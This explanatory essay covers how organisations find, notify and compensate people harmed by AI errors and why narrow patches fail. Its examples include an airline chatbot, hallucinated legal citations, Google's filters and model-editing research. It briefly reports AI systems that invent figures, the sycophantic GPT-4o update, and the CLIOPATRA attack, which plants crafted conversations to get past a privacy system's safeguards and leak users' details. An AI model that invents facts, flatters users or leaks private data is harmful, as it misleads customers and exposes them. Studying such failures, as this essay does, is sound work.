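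A simple search of the records would have led to all three documents. The attorney later stated in an affidavit that she first used AI for legal work on drafts for this lawsuit, starting on 6 January 2025, and that she had contributed to exactly those three filings. The firm needed to ask her which drafts she had used ChatGPT for and then check them in full. Asking about her other cases would also have been worthwhile, because another judge had sanctioned her the day before the July hearing for about twelve invalid citations in an unrelated lawsuit. The Circuit Court of Cook County treated the failure to discover and disclose the full extent of the errors as more serious than the original mistake.

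Butler Snow hired outsiders to do its review, while Goldberg Segalla's errors came to light only when its opponents, who had a motive to find more, went looking. An airline's customers have no lawyers rereading their conversations for errors, so it would be sensible for the airline to have someone outside the chatbot team read the elusion sample.

The definition of an affected output can change the result as much as the choice of who reads the outputs. In April 2026 the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell admitted that a bankruptcy motion contained AI hallucinations and reviewed everything else it had filed in the matter. Its letter to the judge, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), reports no AI errors in the other filings but corrects 21 paragraphs or notes in five of them, as many as in the motion itself. The firm described the errors in those five filings as almost entirely clerical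 and did not believe that AI had caused them.

Most of the corrections fit that description, such as wrong paragraph numbers. But one changes the titles of two human rights reports, a mistake that either a person or a language model could make. The second search found 21 errors if the class is "errors the judge might rely on", but none if it is "errors made by AI". Butler Snow faced the same choice, and its reviewers set aside anything that looked like human error. Sorting errors by cause helps in deciding what to repair, but the cause makes no difference to the person who received the error. An airline that finds a wrong deadline typed by a human agent should therefore add that customer to its list too.

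### What a search of the logs cannot find

A search can only find conversations that still exist. Suppose the airline deletes its logs after 30 days and begins its lookback on the last day of the six weeks. The logs for the first 12 of the 42 days are already gone, and with them perhaps 29% of the affected conversations. A search that finds 86% of the remainder finds about 61% of all the affected conversations. An elusion test can't detect this loss, because it samples only from conversations that still exist. The airline should therefore suspend deletion as soon as it takes a complaint seriously, before it knows the cause.

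Other records sometimes supply what the AI system's own records lack. Booking and claims systems usually keep data longer than a chatbot does, so the airline can at least list customers who claimed between day 31 and day 90. Someone else may also hold the evidence. For example, the Austin school district's bus cameras recorded Waymo's driverless taxis passing stopped school buses.

Errors of omission are harder to find because the text contains nothing wrong. For example, the assistant might correctly explain the 30-day limit to people whose flights the airline cancelled, but never mention that a different rule lets them claim at any time. A judge model that looks for unsupported figures would pass all these conversations, and so might a human reviewer who sees only the text.

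In this case, the search has to start from the customers. The airline can list everyone booked on a cancelled flight, match the list with its conversations, and look for those in which the assistant never mentioned the other rule. It could also replay old questions through the repaired assistant and compare the new answers with the old ones. Replaying can expose omissions nobody thought to look for, but a language model rarely gives the same answer twice, so most of the differences will be harmless. Replaying a conversation also works only until the new answer departs from the old one, because the customer wrote the next message in reply to the old answer.

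### The objection to rereading conversations

The airline's customers wrote to a chatbot about their refunds, and some will have mentioned a death, an illness or a divorce. They probably did not expect an employee to read it weeks later. In the worked example, staff read 5,000 conversations, and 2,596 of them contained no error, so those customers lost some privacy without any benefit.

Reducing how much staff read is a better answer than saying that the airline already holds the conversations and reads them to help the people who wrote them. That justification is fair for the 2,404 customers whose wrong answers the staff found, but it does little for the others. Staff don't need names to judge whether a figure is invented, so software can remove personal details and show the reviewer only the reply, the passages behind it and a sentence or two of context. A separate team can then match the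 confirmed cases to customers. Searching by records exposes even less, because staff can do most of the narrowing with the logs before anybody opens a conversation.

The elusion sample is the hardest part to defend on these grounds, since almost everyone in it is unaffected by design. But without it, the airline can't tell whether it missed a hundred people or a thousand. Using two thousand redacted excerpts to find out seems reasonable when people have lost money. The argument would be much weaker if the fault only made the assistant's tone annoying.

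AI companies have looked for ways to study conversations without having people read them. Anthropic introduced one such system, Clio, in 2024. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's weaknesses, describes how it works. One language model extracts a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, and is told to leave out anything that identifies the user. The system then groups similar conversations, and another model summarizes each group. Finally, a model grades each summary for privacy from 1 (contains names or similar identifiers) to 5 (contains only general details). An analyst would see that many people had asked about voucher expiry dates without seeing what any of them wrote.

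These protections rely on language models following instructions, and they can fail. The attack in *CLIOPATRA* inserts specially written conversations into the data, which can get past the safeguards and leak details from a target's conversation into the results. *CanaryBench* (2026) stress-tests summaries of this kind for leaks.

*Urania* (2025) is stricter. It uses *differential privacy*, adding random noise to guarantee that the published results would be almost equally likely whether or not any particular conversation was in the data. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that this guarantee protects a single conversation, but not a user who has had many conversations and so can influence the results in several places at once.

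Tools like these could help the airline discover that its assistant invents voucher dates, perhaps before anyone complains. They can't list the customers who were given an invented date, because they are designed to hide individual conversations. Somebody at the airline still has to open the conversations in that group and match them to bookings.

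## How should affected people be told and put right?

The airline should write to every customer it knows the assistant misinformed, and where its records show a loss, it should repay the customer without requiring a claim. Deciding what to do about customers who may have received a wrong answer is harder. The search for invented figures confirmed 2,404 cases, and the sample suggested that about 390 more remain among the 195,000 conversations nobody read. The airline could write to everyone who used the chatbot, but nearly all of them would get a warning about a problem they never had.

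### Whom to tell

Let *p* be the chance that a customer received an invented figure. Let *B* be the average loss that a notice would prevent for a customer who did, and *C* the cost of sending one to a customer who did not, including the reader's time and any calls to the helpline. On average, a notice does more good than harm if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

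Suppose 15% of customers who receive a wrong figure lose money because of it, as 60 of the 400 did in the first version of the example, and they lose £100 each. If one in five acts on the notice, *B* is 0.15 × £100 × 0.2 = £3. If an unnecessary email costs 50p, the threshold is 0.50 / 3.50, or about 14%. The airline should then email any customer with at least a one-in-seven chance of having received an invented figure. (This treats each conversation as a different customer.)

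| Group | Customers | Chance of an invented figure | What the airline should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 2,404 | Nearly 100% | Send a personal notice with redress |
| Flagged by the search, then cleared by a reviewer | 600 | 17%, if reviewers missed 100 | Read again, then write to those confirmed |
| Unread, but the reply contains a figure | About 40,000 | About 1% | Add a line to an email it is sending anyway |
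| Unread, with no figure in the reply | About 155,000 | Almost none | Nothing |

When *p* is close to 1, a notice is worth sending however small the loss. The threshold is meant for cases where the airline is unsure who was affected, so it doesn't justify ignoring customers it has identified, even if they lost only a few pounds.

The 600 cleared conversations are just above the threshold. A second person could reread them all in about ten hours, which would spare most of the 500 unaffected customers a false alarm.

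Emailing all 195,000 customers whose replies were not read would prevent about £1,170 of losses but waste about £97,300 worth of time for the airline and unaffected customers. The sample left much doubt about how many errors the search had missed, but this hardly affects the decision about personal notices. Even at the upper estimate of 1,010 missed errors, each of the 40,000 customers whose replies contained a figure would have only a 2.5% chance of being affected. But a line in a routine email might take only a penny's worth of each reader's attention. If it prompted half as many people to act as a personal notice would, *B* would be £1.50 and the threshold about 0.7%, which the 40,000 would meet if the central estimate is right.

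The size of the loss matters much more. At the same response rate, an average loss of about £1,650 lowers the threshold for a personal notice to 1%. If the assistant had wrongly told travellers that their insurance covered surgery abroad, the airline should probably write to all 40,000.

### The case against telling so many people

Hospitals face a more frightening version of this decision when a mistake may have exposed patients to infection. Maguire, Bokhour and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the implementation of a national disclosure policy for large-scale adverse events*, studied nine such incidents at hospitals run by the US Veterans Health Administration. In some, staff had cleaned endoscopes improperly or reused insulin pens. The hospitals had to notify between 168 and 6,805 patients per incident. The risk of catching HIV or hepatitis from such a mistake is often very low, so a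 notice can alarm thousands of people who turn out to be healthy.

But an infected patient may have no other reason to take a blood test, so *B* is also large. The hospitals also set up testing clinics and telephone lines for worried patients. One patient was glad the hospital had phoned, because "it kept me from being shocked". Careful contact can therefore reduce *C* without leaving anyone out.

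Another objection is that every unnecessary notice makes the next one easier to ignore. The airline should count this as part of *C*, and it is a good reason not to write individually about trivial faults. A notice can also help readers work out whether it applies to them. *Addressing redress letters* (2018) describes a trial of this approach by the FCA and a firm that was inviting customers to have past financial advice reviewed. Only some of them were due compensation, so the letter aimed to attract replies from those people without encouraging the others. The airline's routine email could list the correct deadlines and fees so that customers can compare them with what the assistant told them.

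Contacting people can also expose private information. Couples sometimes share an email account, and a message about a bereavement fare or a cancelled trip could reveal something one had kept from the other. If the chatbot belonged to a clinic or a debt charity, the sender's name alone might reveal too much. The airline can use a neutral subject line and show the details only after the customer logs in, but a vague message is easier to overlook and looks more like a scam.

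The organisation's lawyers may object that a notice admits liability. That is a serious concern when losses are large and disputed, but if the airline repays the loss when it sends the notice, most customers have little left to sue for. Some hospitals combine disclosure, an explanation, an apology and compensation in a single programme. *Patients at the centre after a health care incident*, a review of such programmes, suggests that hospitals adopt them partly to avoid lawsuits, though this doesn't establish that the programmes reduce lawsuits. Silence is also risky. The Chicago court treated Goldberg Segalla's incomplete disclosure as worse than the original false citations.

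An honest correction can also damage an organisation's reputation. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed simulated Twitter feeds to participants and found that news outlets' retractions made readers' beliefs more accurate but reduced their trust in the outlet. The airline might well lose some goodwill in the same way, but that loss would fall on the airline rather than the people it writes to, so it doesn't belong in *C*.

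### When to tell them

The airline should first tell the customers who can still avoid a loss. In the version of the example with the wrong help page, suppose the page misinformed 400 people at a steady rate over six weeks and the 30-day limit ran from each conversation. By the time the airline corrected the page, about 115 customers would already have missed the limit, and nine or ten more would miss it every day. If managers then spent two weeks approving the wording of an email, more than 130 others would miss it in that time.

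Waiting for approval caused this kind of delay at the veterans' hospitals. Maguire and colleagues interviewed 97 people, including managers, staff, patients and officials. Managers described daily calls with regional and national offices, and one hospital director said that waiting weeks for approval of the letters had contributed to "the perception of hiding information". Some employees first heard about the incident from the news. An airline should therefore brief its helpline staff before the emails go out, since customers will call with questions.

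But a notice sent too early can be wrong. During the pandemic, Facebook notified people who had interacted with false posts about COVID-19 that it had since removed. According to Rosen (2020), *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a company post with later additions, Facebook began in February 2021 to remove claims that the virus was man-made. It stopped that May because investigations into the virus's origin were continuing. Anyone it had told in the meantime that such a claim was false would have needed a second message.

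The airline can avoid this problem by limiting its first message to what it has checked. It knows within minutes that the real deadline is 30 days. Finding out why the assistant gave a different one may take weeks, so the airline can explain that later.

### What a usable notice contains

The customer needs to know what the assistant told her, what is true, what she should do now and what the airline is offering. For example:

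> Subject: We gave you the wrong refund deadline<br>
> You flew with us on 12 March (booking K7QX2). On 20 March our chat assistant told you that you had 90 days to claim a refund. That was wrong, as our limit is 30 days. Because of our mistake, we will accept your claim until 10 June. You can make it from your bookings page, and you don't need to explain why it is late. If we have already refused your claim for being late, we are now paying it to the card you used, and you don't need to do anything. If our mistake cost you more than the refund, you can reply to tell us. We will not ask for your card details. You can check that this message is genuine by logging in to your account, where you will find a copy.

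Real notices vary widely in how much of this they include. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. In January 2025 the FTC's *Decision and Order* required DoNotPay to identify everyone who had first subscribed from 2021 to 2023. The company had 180 days to email a prescribed notice to those whose addresses it had, and if it identified more customers later, it had 30 days to write to them. After a year it had to report, under penalty of perjury, how many it had identified.

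In its email to customers, DoNotPay says that the FTC considers some of its advertising false. It neither admits nor denies this, says it has stopped making the claims, and links to more information about the settlement. A customer who had used the service to write a legal demand would not learn from the email whether the document might be defective or whether to have a lawyer check it. The email also doesn't mention money, although the order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 that the FTC could use for refunds. The notice probably has so little practical advice because the case was about advertising. But it would be a poor model for an airline, whose customers need to know what to do about a specific wrong answer.

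OpenAI's notice of March 2023 was more useful. A bug had let some ChatGPT users see titles from other people's chat histories. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the bug may also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The company combined several sources of data to identify these subscribers and then notified them. The email, quoted in Vumetric's *A bug revealed ChatGPT users’ chat history, personal and billing data*, gave the date, the length of the window and the page on which a stranger might have seen the details. It listed those details as name, billing address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number.

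OpenAI believed that very few of these people's details had reached anyone else, but it wrote to all of them. This was sensible by the threshold rule, because a person who received a false alarm had to do little more than check a card statement. OpenAI's account mentions individual notices only about payment details. It doesn't mention any to users whose chat titles may have been visible, which would have been the more embarrassing leak for some people.

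### How wording and channel affect the response

Small changes to a letter can greatly affect how many people reply. *Encouraging consumers to claim redress* (Adams and Hunt, 2013) reports a randomised trial with a British financial firm that was writing to 195,140 former customers about failings in its sales process. Every customer who phoned to say they felt misled received a refund. The researchers varied seven features of the mailing independently, giving 128 combinations. About half the customers received each change to the envelope or letter, and about 20,000 were assigned a reminder, which the firm sent only if they had not replied after three weeks.

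| Change | Effect on the share who claimed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clearer, more prominent bullet points at the top | +3.9 |
| Text shortened by 40% and simplified | +1.4 |
| A sentence in bold saying that a claim takes five minutes | +1.4 |
| "Act quickly" message on the envelope | +0.2 |
| Regulator's logo | No clear effect |
| Chief executive's signature instead of "Customer Team" | −0.3 |
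| Reminder, among people who had not replied after three weeks | +2.6 |

Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the firm's original letter led about 1.5% of recipients to claim, and that the five helpful changes together raised this to 11.9%. The actual rates among customers who received those two versions were 1.3% and 11.5%. Reminders worked best when sent after three weeks, the earliest time tested, and each further week of delay reduced the response by about half a percentage point. Reminders also brought customers extra compensation worth more than twice what the firm spent on posting them.

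Even so, nearly nine in ten people who received the best version did not claim. The average refund was only £21, some customers had already received one, and others may have been happy with how the firm had treated them. Adams and Hunt also report that about 20% of the firm's current customers responded to its letters, which is the basis for the assumption that one in five airline customers would act on a notice.

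Urgency seems to work less well than clarity. Belton, Human and colleagues (2026), in *Motor finance redress scheme firm-led communications*, asked 10,006 people to imagine receiving one of five letters about a compensation scheme for car finance. After seeing a dense, formal letter, 70% said they would be likely to join. A plain-English version raised the figure to 72%. A version with prominent sums of money and urgent calls to action lowered it to 67%, and readers also found it less legitimate and less trustworthy. Far more people say they will reply than actually do, but the comparison between letters is still useful.

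In the same project, researchers questioned 51 people in more depth, and many said they would at first be suspicious of any unexpected offer of compensation. They trusted a letter more if it contained accurate details of their own agreement, did not ask for further personal information and gave them a way to check it independently. Most thought post was safer than email, although some wanted both. The airline can cheaply provide a second channel by putting the same message in the customer's account.

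A phone call may be better when the news is more serious. Most of the patients whom Maguire and colleagues interviewed disliked the certified letters that hospitals had used, and preferred a call followed by an ordinary letter. They also wanted more detail about what had happened, so that they could judge their own risk. Hearing bad news by phone doesn't appear to cause more anxiety than hearing it in person. *The Disclosure of Bad News Over the Phone vs. in Person* combined three studies with 285 patients and found no difference, though three small studies could easily miss a modest one.

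### Do late corrections change what people believe?

A notice may arrive weeks after the wrong answer, when the customer has already planned around it. The closest experiment tested corrections to false posts on social media. Avaaz's *Correcting the Record* (2020) reports the study, which the campaign group commissioned from the political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood. They showed 2,000 Americans an imitation Facebook feed with up to five false posts, then a second feed that corrected some of them. The corrections reduced belief in the false posts by about half on average, and by 42% to 61.5% for individual posts.

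Avaaz was campaigning for Facebook to send such corrections, so it had an interest in the result, but the *Journal of Politics* later published the study. George Washington University's *Corrections On Facebook News Feed Reduces Misinformation* notes that the simulation left out the influence of friends. The simulation also tested people soon after they had seen the false posts. In earlier tests of the design, Avaaz found that over half of users did not believe the corrections because they had never heard of Facebook issuing any. An airline's customers might be just as surprised to hear that a chatbot had misled them, which is another reason to put a copy of the notice in their accounts.

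Corrections also fade from memory. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, showed 2,683 people 36 headlines and tested them again a week later. "True" or "false" labels shown just after each headline reduced later mistakes by 25%, compared with 9% for labels shown alongside it. This suggests that a correction can work after the error, though in this experiment it came within moments. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, ran eight experiments during the 2020 US election campaign and found that the effects of fact-checks lasted but weakened over time. The airline should therefore send a reminder shortly before the deadline, because a customer may only half-remember something about 90 days.

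Facebook's pandemic notices could have provided much better evidence, because real users received them some time after seeing false posts. The first notices, in April 2020, directed people to a list of debunked myths. According to Engadget's *Facebook adds new notifications for COVID-19 misinformation*, these notices were widely criticised as vague. That December, Facebook began showing users the post in question, how they had interacted with it and why it was false. Rosen attributes the redesign to research into what people found most helpful, but gives no results. The notices went only to people who had liked, commented on or otherwise reacted to a post, so they missed those who had only read it.

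There is little evidence on how notices affect patients, either. Maguire and colleagues could interview patients or relatives at only four of the nine sites, partly because some hospital directors feared that interviews would upset people again. Adams, Bowditch and colleagues (2026) studied the Australian state of Victoria, where the law requires health services to notify and apologise to patients after serious incidents. Their paper, *Patient and Family Perspectives on Statutory Duty of Candour*, describes the evidence on how such laws affect patients as still limited. The airline's correction is probably easier to accept than most of those in the experiments, because a refund deadline isn't a political issue and the customer gains by believing the correction.

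### Paying people who do not apply

If the airline repays only customers who reply, most of the money may go unclaimed. At the response rates in the letter trial, about one of the sixty airline customers who lost a refund would claim if sent the trial firm's original letter, and about seven if sent the best one. Even at the 20% rate for current customers, only twelve would claim. The airline's customers are owed more than £21, which should help, although Adams and Hunt found that an extra £10 was associated with only 0.05 percentage points more replies to the average letter.

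Regulators have had the same difficulty with schemes that people must opt into. After a scandal over the Arch Cru investment funds, advisers had to ask clients whether they wanted their cases reviewed. Few clients of some advisers opted in, so the regulator wrote directly to those advisers' clients to ask whether they had been properly informed, as Reichman reported in *FCA writes to advised Arch Cru clients over low redress opt-ins*.

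Automatic payment avoids this problem when the organisation knows who lost money and how much. The airline has a record of every claim it refused as late, so it can match those claims to its list of misinformed customers and refund the cards they used. Customers who never applied are not in those records, so they still need a notice and a simple way to claim. Some people may also have lost more than the refund, for instance by turning down another offer because they relied on the wrong deadline. They should still be able to ask for more after accepting an automatic payment.

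An organisation can also offer something to everyone, without identifying who was affected. Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers on 23 April 2026, the same day it published an explanation of the faults in Claude Code. The reset was quick, and it suited people whose allowance had run out early because of the caching bug. But it gave the same benefit to subscribers who had noticed nothing, and it didn't help those who, Nolan reports, had already cancelled.

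The reset did not repair past work either. The programmer whose database column the model renamed would still have a broken payroll program. The dates in Anthropic's explanation were more useful to them than the extra allowance because they showed which sessions to check. Anthropic did not mention contacting affected users individually, and users who never read its engineering blog might not have known to check their work.

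As a general remedy for customers its search missed, the airline could accept refund claims for 90 days from anyone who used the assistant during the six weeks, whatever it had told them. Some customers who always knew the real limit would get a refund they were not due, but nobody would have to prove what the assistant had said. This would not help customers whom the assistant had given an invented fee or voucher date, so the airline would still need to include the correct fees and dates in its routine email.

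## Why do many fixes stop only the reported example?

Many fixes stop only the reported example because one wrong answer rarely shows how far a fault extends, and the narrowest fix usually closes the complaint fastest. An airline may write to the customers its assistant misled and repay those who lost money, but the assistant will keep misleading new customers until someone repairs the fault.

A *patch* is any change meant to stop a failure, from blocking one question to retraining the model. An *overfitted* patch stops the reported example but not the rest of the failure class. The term "overfitted" comes from statistics, where a model that fits its examples too closely does badly on new ones.

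### Seven kinds of patch

Suppose the airline's model tends to invent figures, and 400 of the roughly 2,800 affected conversations were about the refund deadline. The airline could respond in at least seven ways, listed roughly from narrowest to broadest.

| Patch | What the airline would do | What it tends to miss | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one query | Send the complainant's exact question to a human agent | The same question in other words | Very little |
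| Filter a word | Withhold any reply containing "90 days" | "Three months", and every other invented figure | Correct replies about things that do last 90 days |
| Add a prompt instruction | Tell the model that the limit is 30 days | Invented fees and voucher dates | Other behaviour that the new wording happens to affect |
| Correct a source | Add help pages for the fees and dates customers ask about | Topics that still have no page | Answers for which the old text was right |
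| Edit or retrain the model | Ask the provider to change the weights | Rewordings and related facts | Unrelated abilities |
| Roll back | Return to an earlier model or prompt | Faults the earlier version shares | Improvements made since then |
| Switch the feature off | Stop the assistant answering refund questions | The same fault in other features | All the correct answers |

The instruction about the 30-day limit would correct at most 400 of the 2,800 conversations. But the assistant would answer the complainant's question correctly, so engineers who replayed only her conversation would think the patch had fixed the problem.

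A broader instruction, such as "give no figure that is not in the help pages", would cover more cases of the same failure but could also prevent correct answers. A customer who flew on 12 March might ask for the last day on which she can claim. The assistant has to calculate that date because it isn't in the help pages, so a model that followed the instruction literally would refuse to answer. Anthropic had a similar problem when its limit on the length of Claude Code's replies also made the model worse at programming.

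A patch has to match the cause of the failure, so a broader one isn't always better. If a single help page has the wrong number, correcting that page fixes every failure the error causes, and retraining the model would waste money.

### Google removes its summaries of liver tests

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that some of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, gave misleading health information. For example, a search for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" produced a list of numbers with little context that didn't account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts warned that seriously ill people could think their results were normal and skip follow-up appointments, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*.

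Google then removed the summaries for that question and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". The Guardian found that slightly different searches, "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", still produced them (LFT stands for liver function test). Google said it was reviewing the new examples.

TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) reports that the technology site TechCrunch tried the variations several hours after the Guardian's story appeared and found no summaries for any of them. Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, a separate search feature that also uses AI to write answers. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reports that two days after the story, the original two questions still brought up only excerpts from ordinary search results.

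TechCrunch's tests don't show how broad Google's patch was by then, because they used variations that the Guardian had already published. Google could have blocked those one by one, or it could have stopped summarising liver tests altogether. Unpublished searches would have been better evidence. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) reports that summaries still appeared for cancer and mental health topics that experts had also criticised. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, welcomed the removals but told the Guardian that they amounted to "nit-picking a single search result".

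Google disputed part of the criticism, saying its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was "not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. Google would not comment on individual removals, but said it works on "broad improvements" when summaries lack context.

Google's clinicians and its critics could both be right about many of the examples. A range can match a reputable website and still mislead a patient whose test it doesn't apply to. Hebditch also objected that the summaries did not warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. That is an error of omission, so checking the numbers would not reveal it. (IBTimes UK reports that some of the ranges did differ substantially from accepted medical guidance.)

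Removing the summaries was still a reasonable first step, because it took little time and patients who searched in those words no longer saw the summaries. But if the fault is that Google's system summarises medical ranges without the context patients need, it could do the same with kidney or thyroid tests, and blocking liver searches would not prevent that.

### Filters on words and names

A word filter blocks anything a user types or a system produces that contains a listed word. It covers more cases than a block on one question, but it still depends on the wording.

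The best-known example began in 2015, when the software engineer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised and said its training data had contained too few photos of Black people. It stopped the app from using the label and promised to work on longer-term improvements, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. After a 2018 test recorded in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, Google confirmed that it was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

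The block in Google Photos was still there in May 2023. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that when the New York Times searched 44 pictures, the app found the cats and kangaroos but none of the apes or monkeys. Google said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app had much the same gap, and a search for "gorilla" found only pictures containing the word, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape.

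Google had a reasonable case for the filter, since few people need to search their photos for gorillas and repeating the mistake even once would be a serious insult. The filter also protected every user, not just the man who complained. But it hid one result of poor recognition without improving the recognition. It did nothing for people with dark skin whom the software misidentified in other ways, and Google presumably felt less pressure to finish the longer-term work once the offensive label was gone.

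A filter can block searches it should allow and still miss related terms. In August 2026 a user complained that Google Photos would not search their own pictures for "cannabis" or "weed", although they said cannabis was legal where they lived. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports that searching for "hemp" brought up the same pictures.

In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely said that he had gone to prison for bribery. He was actually the whistleblower. OpenAI eventually added a filter on his name, according to TechSpot, and by December 2024 users had found four other names that ChatGPT would not write. A sixth, "David Mayer", had also been blocked but worked again by then. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the filter worked on the model's output, so ChatGPT would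 stop partway through a conversation and show an error message.

The name filter also blocked a lot of harmless text. TechRound reports that users had trouble getting ChatGPT to do unrelated tasks if their prompt contained a blocked name. For instance, a teacher with a pupil called Brian Hood might not have been able to get help with a class list.

The filter also missed many cases. Willison (2024) noted that it affected only OpenAI's ChatGPT apps and not its API, through which other companies use the models, so a chatbot built by another company could still have repeated the false story about Hood. The filter also didn't protect people whose names weren't on the list, although the model could invent a crime for any of them.

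### Giving the model better information

A deployer can also give the model the true answer instead of blocking the false one. The airline's engineers can do this by correcting a help page, without changing the model. They also have to update the copy that the search uses and any translations or PDFs that repeat the old figure. Correcting a source causes few new errors unless the old text was right for some customers. If 90 days is the real limit for one type of fare, replacing it with 30 everywhere would make the answer wrong for those customers.

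Web search can do something similar for a general chatbot. ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as a murderer. It stopped after OpenAI let it search the web, according to noyb, the privacy campaign group that took up his case. But noyb said the false information was still in the system, Dawn (2025) reports. If noyb is right, ChatGPT could repeat the story whenever it answers without searching or finds nothing useful. Web search would also have helped other people about whom ChatGPT had invented stories, provided that accurate information about them was online.

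### Editing a few of the model's weights

*Model editing* means changing a small number of a model's weights to alter one fact. Some methods find the layers that seem to store the fact and calculate a small change to them. In principle, a provider could use such an edit to correct a false claim in every product built on the model.

Researchers usually judge an edit by three measures. An example from *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates all three. The edit is meant to teach a model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola.

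| Measure | Test question | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the edited case ("reliability") | "To whom was Grete Stern married?" | The model gives the new answer |
| Success on rewordings ("generalization") | "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" | The model gives the new answer |
| Effect on unrelated inputs ("locality") | "When was the clock tower built in London?" | The answer does not change |

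An overfitted edit succeeds on the first question and fails on the second. An edit that causes a *regression*, where something that used to work now fails, does badly on the third.

Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96% on the edited case. Yang and colleagues tested six methods on questions a model had originally got wrong, and found an average success rate of 38.5%. The difference came mostly from how researchers had tested the edits. In the earlier tests, researchers supplied the correct answer piece by piece while the model was writing. If the model began with the wrong first name, that piece counted as a mistake, but the model then continued from the correct one, "Horacio", and could earn partial credit for the surname. Researchers also cut off the reply at the length of the correct answer, so a model that wrote the right name and then contradicted it still passed.

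One editing method scored 98.3% with help that real users don't get, but 1.2% under realistic conditions, mainly because its edited models tended to give the right answer and then add something false. An airline customer who reads "30 days" and then "90 days" is not much better off than before the fix.

Some of the better methods corrected fewer answers when the questions were reworded. ROME, a widely used method, corrected the model Llama-2-7b-chat's answers to 58.5% of the original questions, but only 41.1% when Yang and colleagues rephrased them. Single edits had little effect on answers to unrelated questions.

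Repeated edits did much more damage. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits to the same model, average success fell to about 10%. This is a serious problem for a provider that wants to answer each complaint with its own edit, because later edits could undo earlier ones. The study used small models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

### A better repair for code models

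More recent methods do considerably better. Software libraries change, and a model trained before a change keeps writing code for the old version. In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repaired this fault in three open code models, using 1,330 programming tasks in Python and Rust. For each task, the repair method received a description of the change and one correct solution. The repaired model then had to solve the task from a differently worded prompt that did not describe the change.

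The repair method ASTRA solved 66.7% of the tasks on average, compared with 48.4% for the best existing method and 20.1% for the unrepaired models. ASTRA changed fewer than 1% of the neurons in the part of the network it repaired, and a repair took about three seconds.

Two features of ASTRA reduce overfitting. It fits the repair to four wordings of the same request, and success fell by 6.5 percentage points when Gu and colleagues used only one. It also keeps adjusting the model until each correct token scores well above the next-best token. When they required only a fifth of that margin, success fell by 31.4 points. A repair that only just corrects the reported example is therefore likely to fail when someone words the request slightly differently.

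Gu and colleagues also tried a terse style of prompt unlike any of the four wordings. On a third of the tasks, ASTRA's success rose from 64.7% to 70.9% with the new style, while the unrepaired models did slightly worse. This is good evidence that the repairs did not depend on the original phrasing.

The repairs had small side effects on the two larger models. A score comparing each model's code on unrelated problems with the standard solutions fell by 0.1% for one and 2.0% for the other. It fell by 4.1% for the smallest model, where each repair altered a larger share of the neurons.

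It is less clear how far each repair extends. The test reworded the same programming task, so it gives little evidence about other programs that use the same function. Gu and colleagues also started from the original model for every repair, so their results don't show whether a thousand of these repairs could coexist in one model, which is where the older methods failed badly.

### Retraining the model

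A provider can also retrain the model on new examples, which changes many more weights. This can remove a general tendency but may replace it with the opposite one. In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, Santillana (2026) retrained a very small Spanish-language security model that almost never used its tools, such as a command line. After retraining, the share of correctly formed tool calls on the training examples rose from 10% to 96%.

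But the repaired model used tools too often. When a prompt mentioned a command or a known security flaw but did not call for a tool, the model answered without one only 17% of the time. The repair may not be the only reason, since a sister model without the repair did so only 9% of the time. The result also comes from one researcher working with very small models. Still, if a provider retrained the airline's model on hundreds of examples about the 30-day limit, the assistant could easily start answering "30 days" when somebody asks about lost baggage.

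Retraining is slow as well. OpenAI's next model inherited the habit of mentioning goblins because its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

### Rolling back or switching the feature off

Rolling back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, can stop a whole class of failures before anyone understands it. But this works only if a recent change introduced the fault. If the airline's model has always invented figures, there is no good version to return to. A rollback also removes everything else in the update, which may include fixes for other people's complaints.

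In January 2025, Apple went beyond the reported example and suspended its AI-written summaries for all news and entertainment apps while it worked on improvements. The summaries combined news alerts on Apple's phones, and the BBC had complained about one that appeared under its name and falsely said a murder suspect had shot himself.

Apple did not have to predict which headlines its system would garble next, whereas Google had to decide which searches to block. But Apple's users lost the accurate news summaries along with the false ones. The fix was also limited, because Apple continued to summarise alerts from other kinds of app. If the system generally tended to misread short messages, it could still summarise a relative's text falsely, with no broadcaster to complain about the error.

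### Patches written from ten failures

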